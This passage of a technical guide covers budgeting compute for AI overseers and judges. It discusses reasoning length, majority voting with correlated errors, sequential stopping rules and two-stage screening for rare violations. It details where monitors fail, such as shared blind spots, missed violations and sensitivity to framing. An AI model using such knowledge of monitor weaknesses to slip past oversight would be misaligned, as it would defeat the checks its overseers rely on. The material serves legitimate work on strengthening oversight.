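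Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one of these, it had correctly counted 220 possibilities after 4,000 tokens, then decided it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198. In another 16 cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake. Budget forcing may have caused some of these reversals, since the researchers had the model continue when it was ready to stop.

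The study also leaves the exact budgets at which accuracy peaks uncertain. On the competition problems, accuracy fell from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem out of 60. The counts of changed answers are also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues say that each count covers every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the count from 1,000 tokens should include all the changes counted from 8,000. But they list 31 right answers lost from 1,000 tokens onwards and 61 from 8,000. It is still plausible that easier problems need less reasoning, and this fits other work.

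On a small test set, accuracy can appear to fall with longer reasoning just by chance. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 30 competition problems, so each problem counted for 3.3 percentage points. The model's accuracy was 63.3% at 6,000 tokens, 53.3% at 10,000 and 73.3% at 20,000. If the test had stopped at 10,000 tokens, the model would have seemed to be overthinking.

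All of these models were solving problems. A judge starts with a finished answer and often needs to find only one fault in it, so its best budget could be quite different. Direct evidence on judges is thinner, and most of it compares reasoning with no reasoning. With reasoning, the strong small judges in the study by Laddha and colleagues lost a little accuracy, and the safety classifier described earlier became worse at low false alarm rates. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares individual verdicts from judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped when a judge had to check intermediate steps, made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

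Reasoning can also make a judge easier to influence. Laddha and colleagues told their judges to adopt different attitudes, such as strict or lenient. The strict instruction lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini by 1.4 points when it gave a one-word verdict. When it reasoned, the drop was 11.9 points, as it began to reject correct answers. Larger judges changed much less.

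In the tests with more than one level of reasoning (Islam and Song, Grayzel, and Sun and colleagues), the judge's accuracy rose or stayed about the same as reasoning increased. None of the tests in this section shows accuracy peaking at a moderate budget and then declining, so an operator should look for overthinking but not assume it.

### Recognising a rising, flat or falling curve

A small gain in accuracy at the larger budget can be due to chance. As a rule of thumb, an operator should call the curve rising only if the number of verdicts the extra reasoning corrected (r) minus the number it spoiled (w) exceeds 2√(r + w). With 40 corrected and 20 spoiled, the difference of 20 exceeds the threshold of 15.5. With 30 corrected and 20 spoiled, the difference of 10 is below the threshold of 14.1. The operator should apply the test separately to faulty and sound outputs. If misses fall while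 false alarms rise, the overseer may only have become stricter, so the operator should compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

A single summary figure can hide where accuracy stops rising. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the average slope between all pairs of budgets. Zhou and colleagues tabulate DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on competition problems at six budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and by this measure it rises 1.5 points per thousand tokens. But almost all of the rise came before 8,000 tokens, and the last 4,000 added nothing. The gain from each budget to the next is more useful for deciding where to stop.

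When accuracy stays flat as the overseer reasons for longer, the operator can use the number of changed verdicts to decide what to try next. If many verdicts change but the corrections and new errors cancel out, and a repeat run at the same budget changes a similar number, the variation is mostly chance and combining several verdicts may help. If few verdicts change and the same errors remain, the overseer may lack evidence, criteria or ability. The operator can give it the missing document or a written policy and measure the curve again.

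If accuracy falls as the overseer reasons for longer, the operator should first check the measurement. The overseer may have run out of tokens, or a justified objection may have been labeled as an error. The operator should then compare the best-scoring budget with the larger one again on new cases, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. If accuracy still falls, the operator should separate the cases by difficulty. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and accuracy on them falls from 98% to 96%, while accuracy on the hard ones rises from 60% to 66%. Overall accuracy then falls from 90.4% to 90.0%, even though the larger budget removes 15% of the errors on hard cases.

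## Measuring accuracy as verdicts are repeated and combined

If an overseer is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right about 98% of the time, because the majority fails only when at least five verdicts are wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. If the other eight verdicts copy the first, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the eight extra verdicts use compute without improving accuracy.

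### Between independence and copying

Real repeats fall between these extremes because some cases are more misleading than others. Let q be the probability that a single verdict on a given case is right. Repeated verdicts on the same case are independent, but q varies from case to case. As votes accumulate, the majority becomes almost certainly right if q is above one half and almost certainly wrong if q is below it. The accuracy ceiling is therefore the share of cases with q above one half. In the drift-diffusion model, these are the cases with positive drift.

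Suppose q, the chance that a single verdict is right, is 95% on three quarters of cases and 35% on the rest. A single verdict is then right 80% of the time. A majority of nine verdicts is right on nearly all of the easier cases but on only 17% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 79.3%, slightly worse than that of a single verdict.

The beta-binomial model lets q vary smoothly, following a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The model needs only the average of q and the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same case. A ρ of 0 means independent verdicts and a ρ of 1 means copies. The average of N verdicts is then as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

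effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

However large N becomes, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. For an overseer that is right 80% of the time, the model gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of nine verdicts | Accuracy of a majority of nine | Accuracy with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82.5% | 83.1% |
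| 0.8 | 1.2 | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between votes raises the error rate from 2% to 7%. At a correlation of 0.5, nine votes are 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single verdict, and further votes add at most another 0.6 points.

### Asking the same overseer again

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation in seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged ten times whether an answer was correct, under three prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

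An overseer can have a high correlation and still be accurate. If it is always right on 95% of cases and always wrong on the other 5%, its correlation is 1 and its accuracy is 95%. Asking it again won't remove the remaining errors.

Voting can still help a good verifier. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model to check solutions to competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right verdicts and penalised wrong ones, raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5% as its responses grew longer. The extra length may not explain the whole rise, because training also changed the model. Early in training, accuracy rose quickly while length only fluctuated.

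Shi and Jin then collected 64 verdicts on each of 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American competition. Majority voting reduced both misses and false alarms, and raised accuracy from 94.5% to about 97.5%, where it levelled off. That removed more than half of the errors, but if the verdicts had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been 99.1% accurate.

On AIME 2025 the ceiling was about 96.0%. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to the model's inherent bias, which more verdicts can't remove. The 2025 result is the fairer test, because they used the 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep. But the two ceilings differ by only about 29 solutions out of 1,920, and errors can cluster on a few problems. The verifier misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to one problem.

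More votes can also make a verdict stable without making it right. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the pair. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on more than a quarter of the pairs, but departed from its majority more than 20% of the time on 28% of them. Eleven votes were enough, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote majority. The test had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the majority verdicts were right.

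Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, makes verdicts more repeatable. This removes the variation that voting averages out but can leave other kinds in place. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses under many rewordings of the same request and in both orders. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, two identical calls to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model disagreed less than 1% of the time, down from 35%. The influence of the wording, corrected for random variation, became nearly five times as large.

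The best way to vary the calls depends on the judge. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, random variation between calls made up 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen model and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so repetition could average most of it out. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the responses appeared to matter most. Repeating the question in one order would reproduce that bias, so an operator should ask equally often in both orders. A judge that always prefers the response in the same position will then produce ties, and the operator needs a rule for them. Counting ties as coin tosses instead of as no answer changed the estimated effect of lower temperature on Qwen's accuracy by almost 10 points.

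### Asking different overseers

Different models can still share errors when they judge the same question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For a panel, ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. Here it was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

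The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had erred independently, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these errors may reflect debatable labels, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

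Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli had all nine judges reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. An operator therefore can't assume that the gains from longer reasoning and from a larger panel are additive.

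More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached 98%.

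Weaker models made different mistakes from frontier models. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open judges had an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for the three frontier judges, but its majority was less accurate on RewardBench, at 91.5%. The extra independence didn't make up for the lower quality of the votes. On a safety dataset, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The effective number measures redundancy, so an operator still has to measure the panel's accuracy directly.

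A panel's voting rule can also make it act like a single judge. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* describes a panel of three judges that screened machine-written questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept only those all three approved. Two judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions, and the third approved 36%. The two lenient judges together rejected at most 9%, so nearly every rejection depended on the strict one. Under majority rule, the panel would have approved at least 91% of the questions regardless of how the strict judge voted.

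Approval rates alone can't show whether the strict judge or the lenient ones were right, so the benchmark's developers planted defects, such as a wrong answer key, in questions and tested ten candidate judges on them. Every competent candidate caught all the planted defects. They disagreed about matters of taste, such as whether a question was interesting. More votes on such a criterion wouldn't help until the operator defined it.

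### When a majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable

Precision here means the share of passed outputs that are sound. Majority voting can lower it, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a paper mainly about planning compute budgets, gives the exact condition. It follows from the earlier formula for that share. With b, m and a again standing for the base rate, the miss rate and the false alarm rate, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (1 − a)(1 − b) gives

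precision = 1 / (1 + [b/(1 − b)] × [m/(1 − a)]).

Voting doesn't change the base rate, so it affects precision only through m/(1 − a), the rate at which faulty outputs pass divided by the rate at which sound ones do. If m₁ and a₁ are the error rates of one verdict, and mₖ and aₖ those of a majority of k, voting lowers precision exactly when

mₖ/m₁ > (1 − aₖ)/(1 − a₁).

Precision falls when voting multiplies the pass rate of faulty outputs by a larger factor than the pass rate of sound ones.

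Iyengar checked this with stored verdicts from eight language-model judges, chosen at random for each call, on answers that Llama-3.1-70B had written. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, going from one call to a majority vote of nine raised the miss rate from 0.507 to 0.534 and the share of right answers that passed from 0.931 to 0.955. The pass rate grew by about 5% for wrong answers and 3% for right ones, so the condition holds. If half of all answers were wrong, precision would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%.

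Misses increased because many wrong answers passed most of the judges. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight. A single call might still reach a judge that rejects such an answer, but a majority vote makes rejection much less likely.

The harm was small. Iyengar found that precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision stayed near 72%. The share of problems on which the system selected a right answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so an operator would have gained nothing by paying for nine calls.

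On GPQA's science questions, nine calls helped. Wrong answers passed 25% less often, right answers passed 7% more often, and average precision rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. When the system chose among 64 candidate answers, it selected a right one 4.8 points more often. The same judges and rule had opposite effects on the two tests, so an operator couldn't have predicted the effect from the number of judges.

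Precision can rise even when the miss rate rises. In an example of Iyengar's, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing any given call, and the other wrong answers have a 5% chance. One call then misses 47% of wrong answers, and unlimited voting misses 60%. Suppose 40% of all answers are right. If every call passes the same nine tenths of the right answers and rejects the other tenth, voting can't improve their pass rate, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If every right answer instead has a 60% chance of passing each call, unlimited voting passes them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

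That last case may still be a poor choice for an operator who must catch faults, because more faulty outputs get through. Instead of a simple majority, the operator could require at least six of the eight judges to pass an answer. The miss rate on MATH-500 would then be about one third, compared with 0.507 for a single call. A stricter rule causes more false alarms, just as checking every step can, so the operator should weigh both error rates when choosing how many judges must agree.

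### Finer scores and separate criteria

An operator can also get more information from each verdict instead of collecting more verdicts. A judge that rates work from 1 to 5 usually reports only its most likely score. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model splits its probability between 4 and 5, the work gets a score between them, so two pieces of work that would have tied can receive different scores.

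They compared this change with repetition and with separate criteria on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for software agents. The criteria were whether the attempt met the specification, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Accuracy is again the share of pairs in which the successful attempt outscored the failed one.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Evaluations needed |
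|---|---|---|---|
| Use 20 score tokens instead of one | 73.1% | 77.5% | No more than before |
| Average 16 repetitions | 74.7% | 77.4% | 16 times as many |
| Average three criteria instead of using the best single one | 76.4% | 78.3% | 3 times as many |

The gains come from different starting points, so they can't simply be added, and a sample of 200 attempts is too small to rank methods that differ by a point. The methods differ more clearly in how much compute they use. Finer scoring needs no extra calls, although it needs access to the model's token probabilities, or a workaround where the vendor hides them. A single evaluation with averaged scores was about as accurate as 16 repetitions of a judge that reported only its top score.

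Much of this advantage comes from breaking ties. The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs after one evaluation and on 5.5% after sixteen. In one case, two agents both sped up a database query, but only one had checked that its new query returned the same results as the original. Over 100 runs, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. The verifier, using averaged scores on a 20-point scale, preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

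Repetition would also have helped on that pair. The ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt, so the average of 16 runs would favour the right one about 87% of the time and tie otherwise. Repetition can remove noise such as ties, but neither repetition nor a finer scale can remove a consistent preference for the wrong attempt. Separate criteria are more likely to do so, because they change what the judge is asked. A judge that scores an attempt highly for its fast query may still mark it down for unchecked results when asked only about the specification.

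### Estimating shared error from a pilot

An operator can run a small pilot to find out whether more verdicts are worth the compute. The operator takes cases with known labels, collects about five verdicts on each, and analyses faulty and sound outputs separately. Mixing the two groups would inflate the measured correlation between verdicts, because even a perfect overseer passes the sound outputs and flags the faulty ones.

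Suppose a pilot on 100 faulty outputs gives these results:

| Verdicts out of five that pass the output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of faulty outputs | 55 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Of the 500 verdicts, 150 are passes, so a single verdict has a miss rate of 30%. 30 of the 100 outputs receive at least three passes, so a majority vote of five verdicts also misses 30%. If the verdicts were independent, the majority vote would miss only 16%.

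To estimate ρ, the operator compares the variance of the number of passes with its value for independent verdicts, which is N × m × (1 − m):

1 + (N − 1)ρ = observed variance / [N × m × (1 − m)].

The observed variance is 3.85, whereas independent verdicts would give 5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 1.05. The ratio is 3.67, so the correlation ρ is 0.67. Five verdicts are therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and no number of verdicts can be equivalent to more than 1.5. In the beta distribution with this average and correlation, 29% of faulty outputs have a more than 50% chance of passing on each verdict. A majority vote over unlimited verdicts would therefore reduce the miss rate by only one percentage point.

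For a panel of different models, the operator scores each judge's verdicts as 1 if wrong and 0 if correct, correlates the scores for every pair of judges, and uses the average as ρ. In Kohli's data, the estimated effective number stabilized after about 200 labelled items. The average can hide a group of judges that fail together on one kind of case, so the operator should also check the cases that most judges got wrong.

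The forecast for larger panels depends on ρ and on the shape of the distribution of correct verdicts per case. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, found that this distribution had two peaks, one near all wrong and one near all right. They modelled it as a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy cases and one for hard ones. When fitted to 100 labelled cases, the mixture closely matched the real error rate of majority votes, which stayed level as the panel grew, whereas the formula for independent votes predicted a steady decline.

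Collecting more verdicts per case doesn't make up for having too few cases. Ten verdicts on each of 100 cases are closer to 100 observations than to 1,000. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses on repeated samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent but not when each pair was counted once.

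The pilot should also test alternatives that cost the same, such as using both presentation orders, judging criteria separately or making one call to a better model. Feng and colleagues used a first set of calls to choose between a single verdict and a vote in each of five settings. On 120 new items, the chosen option was 5.9 points better on average than the rejected one.

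## Deciding when to stop and which cases to check further

Most of the experiments described so far gave every case the same compute budget. An operator can often do better by stopping early on clear cases and giving the saved compute to doubtful ones. This requires a rule for when to stop on each case and a way to divide the total budget among cases. Both depend on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does.

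### How the base rate and the costs of errors set the boundaries

Before the overseer looks at an output, the odds of a violation are b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio. In logarithms,

log odds of a violation = ln[b/(1 − b)] + log likelihood ratio.

If one output in 1,000 is a violation, the overseer starts with log odds of −6.9. The log likelihood ratio must reach 6.9 before a violation is as likely as not. A flag from an overseer with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a likelihood ratio of 19, which adds 2.9 to the log odds. One flag raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 1.9%. A second independent flag raises it to 27%, and a third to 87%.

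Even odds are the right place to flag only if both errors cost the same. An overseer that must decide at once should flag when the probability of a violation times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of a sound output times the cost of a false alarm. This puts the threshold at

log likelihood ratio = ln[(1 − b)/b] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 6.9 to 2.3, and a single flag from the overseer above is enough to reach it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about zero, so any net evidence of a violation justifies a flag.

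An overseer that can keep checking needs two boundaries, one on each side of this threshold. They should be further apart when errors do a lot of harm relative to the compute that checking uses. If the operator flags an output once the probability of a violation reaches 50% and passes it once that probability falls to 1 in 10,000, the boundaries are 6.9 above the starting point and 2.3 below it. With the drift from the earlier examples (v/s = 0.5, with time in thousands of tokens), the overseer takes an average of 4,600 tokens to decide on a sound output and 12,000 to decide on a violation.

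The boundary for passing an output is only ten times lower than the base rate, so this overseer still misses 10% of violations. Moving the boundary to 1 in 100,000 cuts the miss rate to 1% but doubles the average compute to 9,200 tokens.

### When the overseer doesn't know how hard a case is

These boundaries stay fixed for as long as the overseer deliberates, which is the best policy if there are only two possibilities and the strength of the evidence is known in advance. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) analyzes the case where that strength is unknown. A decision-maker chooses between two options of unknown value, sees a noisy signal of the difference, and loses a constant amount of utility per unit of time. The larger the difference, the stronger the signal's drift.

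Suppose the running total is still near zero after a long wait. A decision-maker who knows the size of the difference between the options must attribute this to noise and in effect start again, so the stopping boundary stays constant. One who doesn't know the size will conclude that the options are probably almost equal and that continuing would gain little. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this second decision-maker should stop at a difference in estimated value that falls steadily towards zero. The boundary on the running total also shrinks to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, although it need not fall at every moment.

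Waiting loses its value because the longer a case stays undecided, the more likely it is to be unsolvable. Suppose half of an overseer's cases have a v/s of 0.5 and the other half have no drift, so deliberation can't improve accuracy on the second half. With the constant boundary that gives 97.7% accuracy on the solvable cases, 6% of those and 32% of the unsolvable ones are still undecided after 16 units of time. A case still undecided then has an 84% chance of being unsolvable.

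A falling boundary also makes slow decisions less accurate. Among equally difficult cases, the odds that a decision is right depend on the boundary at the moment of stopping, by the same formula as for a constant boundary, so accuracy falls exactly when the boundary does. When difficulty varies, slow decisions also include a larger share of hard cases. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that under the best stopping rule, these effects at least cancel the benefit of the extra evidence, so slower decisions are on average no more accurate than faster ones, provided the decision-maker has correct expectations about how difficulty varies. Waiting longer on a given case would still make the decision more accurate, because the decision-maker would have more evidence, so the result doesn't imply that slow decisions should have come sooner.

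This model assumes that a mistake between nearly equal options does almost no harm, which suits overseers badly because a well-hidden violation can do as much harm as an obvious one. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an earlier model by Bather that fits better, in which the stakes are known and only the strength of the signal is uncertain. The boundary still falls to zero in Bather's model, but more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t. An overseer should therefore give up later than Fudenberg and colleagues' main model implies. Unlike the decision-maker in that model, it can also pass an undecided case to a person or a stronger overseer instead of guessing.

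### Stopping repeated verdicts early

Stopping rules are easiest to apply to repeated verdicts, because the operator can see the running count. Researchers have developed several for question-answering, where a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is used. The same rules work for votes to pass or flag an output.

*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's test to the two most frequent answers. The test compares the hypothesis that the two are equally common with the alternative that the leader gets 50.01% of their combined votes. An alternative of 55% or 60% would be more usual, but Lee and colleagues wanted to detect small differences. They accepted a 5% chance of declaring a leader when there is none and a nearly 95% chance of missing a real one, so that the test could stop early when no answer was dominant.

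With these settings, the test stops sampling when the leader is three votes ahead of the runner-up, because each vote for the leader adds 0.0002 to the log likelihood ratio, each vote for the runner-up subtracts the same amount, and the upper threshold is 0.00048. The lower threshold has no practical effect, because an answer that falls behind is no longer the leader. If two answers are equally common, one will almost certainly get three votes ahead before the limit of 256 samples, so the 5% error rate doesn't hold. The rule works well when one answer dominates. An answer four times as common as its only rival wins 98.5% of the time, while one that is 1.5 times as common wins 77% of the time.

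Models often have a dominant answer, and CONSOL used 64% to 89% fewer tokens than taking 40 votes per question in five combinations of model and test. In four of these, accuracy was unchanged or fell by up to 1.5 percentage points. In the fifth, it rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

Lee and colleagues warn against running an ordinary significance test after every vote, because each test is another chance of a false result. If two answers are equally likely, the first five votes will all go to the same one in 1 case out of 16. The usual one-sided test then gives a p-value of 3.1%, which is low enough to stop and accept that answer. The true error rate is already 6.25% at this first opportunity to stop, and later tests increase it.

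The lead an operator should require depends on how divided the votes usually are, which the operator can learn from past cases. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) uses this information in a stopping rule. When there are only two possible answers, the rule is Wald's test. For a 5% chance of error, it requires a lead of eight votes if the more common answer gets 60% of the votes, as in the earlier example, but only two if it gets 90%.

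With more than two answers, the exact calculation soon becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues count votes for the two leading answers and pool the rest. They prove that when the answer frequencies are known, this method needs no more samples than the exact one as the tolerated error rate approaches zero. In a simulation with eight possible answers and a target of 95%, their rule found the most common answer 96.4% of the time with 12.4 samples on average. A standard rule with no prior information used 24.6 samples and was right 99.5% of the time, so part of the saving came from stopping at an accuracy closer to the target.

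They then estimated the prior from other questions in the same dataset and tested three models on everyday reasoning. With a target of 99%, their rule needed 5 to 9 samples, while the standard rule needed 8 to 12. The standard rule identified each model's most common answer every time, but that answer was correct for only 86% to 90% of the questions.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds however often the operator looks at the votes. It works like a series of bets. The operator names a target answer before sampling and starts with a stake of 1. Each vote for the target multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each vote for its rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the target is no more common than the rival, these bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With only two possible verdicts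 and a λ of 0.5, eight unanimous votes for the target bring the stake above 20.

Open-ended questions need more evidence, because the most common answer might not have appeared yet. CITE therefore requires a stake of 60 for the same 5% error rate. It also requires a lower limit on the target's probability to exceed an upper limit on the probability of any answer not yet seen. On decisions about emergency-room patients, it certified Qwen3-30B's most common answer in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with more scattered answers, it took about 234 samples on average and certified 93% of cases within 512.

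Ota and colleagues stress that such a certificate does not imply that the verdict is correct. If an overseer passes a particular faulty output 90% of the time, the three-vote rule will return "pass" 99.9% of the time, after fewer than four verdicts on average. CITE would also be right to certify "pass", since that is the overseer's most common verdict. The operator needs cases with known outcomes to learn whether the majority verdict is correct.

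### Using known outcomes to stop an agent

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses known outcomes in its stopping rule. After each step of an agent's task, a verifier scores the work so far, and the method decides whether to flag the run as a likely failure. A false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded.

A verifier's successive scores on one run are not independent, since each covers the same work as the last plus one more step. Multiplying separate likelihood ratios, as Wald's test does, would count some evidence twice. E-valuator uses a single ratio for the whole sequence instead:

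M_t = density of the first t scores among failed runs / density of the first t scores among successful runs.

Nobody knows these densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labelled runs. For each step t, they fit a simple statistical model that takes the first t scores and returns g, the probability that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

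M_t = [(1 − g)/g] × [π/(1 − π)].

The second factor cancels the base rate, which leaves only the evidence in the scores.

If these ratios were exact, flagging a run when M_t reached 1/α would keep the false alarm rate at or below α, by the same betting argument as in CITE. Errors in the estimates can break that guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of labelled runs. They record the highest M_t that each successful run reached and set the threshold so that few of these peaks exceed it. Because they use the peaks, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it has. For any α and δ the operator chooses, the false alarm rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as new runs resemble the labelled ones.

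The procedure needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, or it can't flag anything. That is 59 runs if α and δ are both 5%, and 459 if both are 1%. An operator can swap the roles of success and failure to limit the miss rate instead, but then needs at least that many labelled failures. If violations are rare, the operator may have to plant them.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, three of math problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three of questions from other fields (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). In each of 50 random splits, they used 20% of the dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. E-valuator kept false alarms below the chosen limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it compared with other methods as follows.

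| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's own score, compared directly with the limit | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratios with a threshold based on 1/α | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's own score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

The last method also stayed within the limit but caught far fewer failures, partly because its actual false alarm rate was much lower. The table therefore doesn't compare the two methods at equal strictness.

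A limit of 40% is loose for most oversight. In this test, a flag from E-valuator has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.31, or 2.5, which adds only 0.9 to the log odds. That is useful if a third of runs fail, but it makes little difference for a violation whose log odds start at −6.9, a probability of about 0.1%.

Stopping the flagged runs also lowered accuracy. On MATH, it cut token use to 84% of the original and accuracy from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept about 84% of both. The other verifier-based methods did worse, needing over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy, because they flagged failures too late to save much. Sadhuka and colleagues' best reported result on any dataset is 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens. Early stopping is more attractive if the operator can use the saved tokens for a fresh attempt, or if letting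 a failing agent continue could do damage.

Their paper also explains why a well-calibrated score isn't enough to control false alarms. Suppose 99,000 out of 100,000 runs have an accurate success probability of 0.005 as their score, and the other 1,000 have 0.5. Then 495 runs in the large group succeed and 500 in the small one. If an operator flags every run with a score below 0.01, 495 of the 995 successful runs get flagged. That is a false alarm rate of about 50%, not the roughly 1% the operator might expect. The score gives the chance that a flagged run would have succeeded, while the false alarm rate is the chance that a successful run gets flagged, and these can differ greatly when success is rare.

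### A cheap screen before an expensive check

When violations are rare, an overseer that spends the same compute on every output spends most of it on outputs without violations. An operator can avoid this by screening every output with a check that uses little compute and running a more compute-intensive check only on the outputs that the screen flags.

Suppose again that one output in 1,000 is a violation. The screen costs 1 unit per output and has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The check costs 50 units, with rates of 95% and 1%. With both stages, an output counts as flagged only if both of them flag it. If their errors are independent, a million outputs give these results:

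| | Average cost per output | Violations caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 1 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Check alone | 50 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Screen, then check | 3.5 | 903 | 500 | 64% |

The screen flags 5.09% of outputs, so the average compute per output is 1 + 0.0509 × 50, or about 3.5 units. The two stages together use a fourteenth as much compute as running the 50-unit check on every output, and raise a twentieth as many false alarms. But either stage can miss a violation, so overall detection falls to 90%. A more sensitive screen can recover most of the loss. A screen with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 20% would raise overall detection to 94% and average compute to 11 units.

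If both stages are language models, they will probably share some errors. In the next table, each stage's error rates are unchanged, but the two stages' errors are correlated, both on sound outputs and on violations.

| Correlation between errors | Violations caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 903 | 500 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 907 | 2,666 | 25% |
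| 0.2 | 912 | 4,832 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 922 | 9,165 | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 increases false alarms more than fivefold. Detection improves slightly, because the two stages now tend to miss the same violations. Average compute stays at 3.5 units in every row, so the operator can't detect the problem by monitoring compute use. The operator can detect it by measuring the check's false alarm rate on sound outputs that the screen has flagged, which is 1% if errors are independent and nearly 10% at a correlation of 0.2. Giving the check different evidence, for example by letting it run the code that the screen only reads, may lower this rate.

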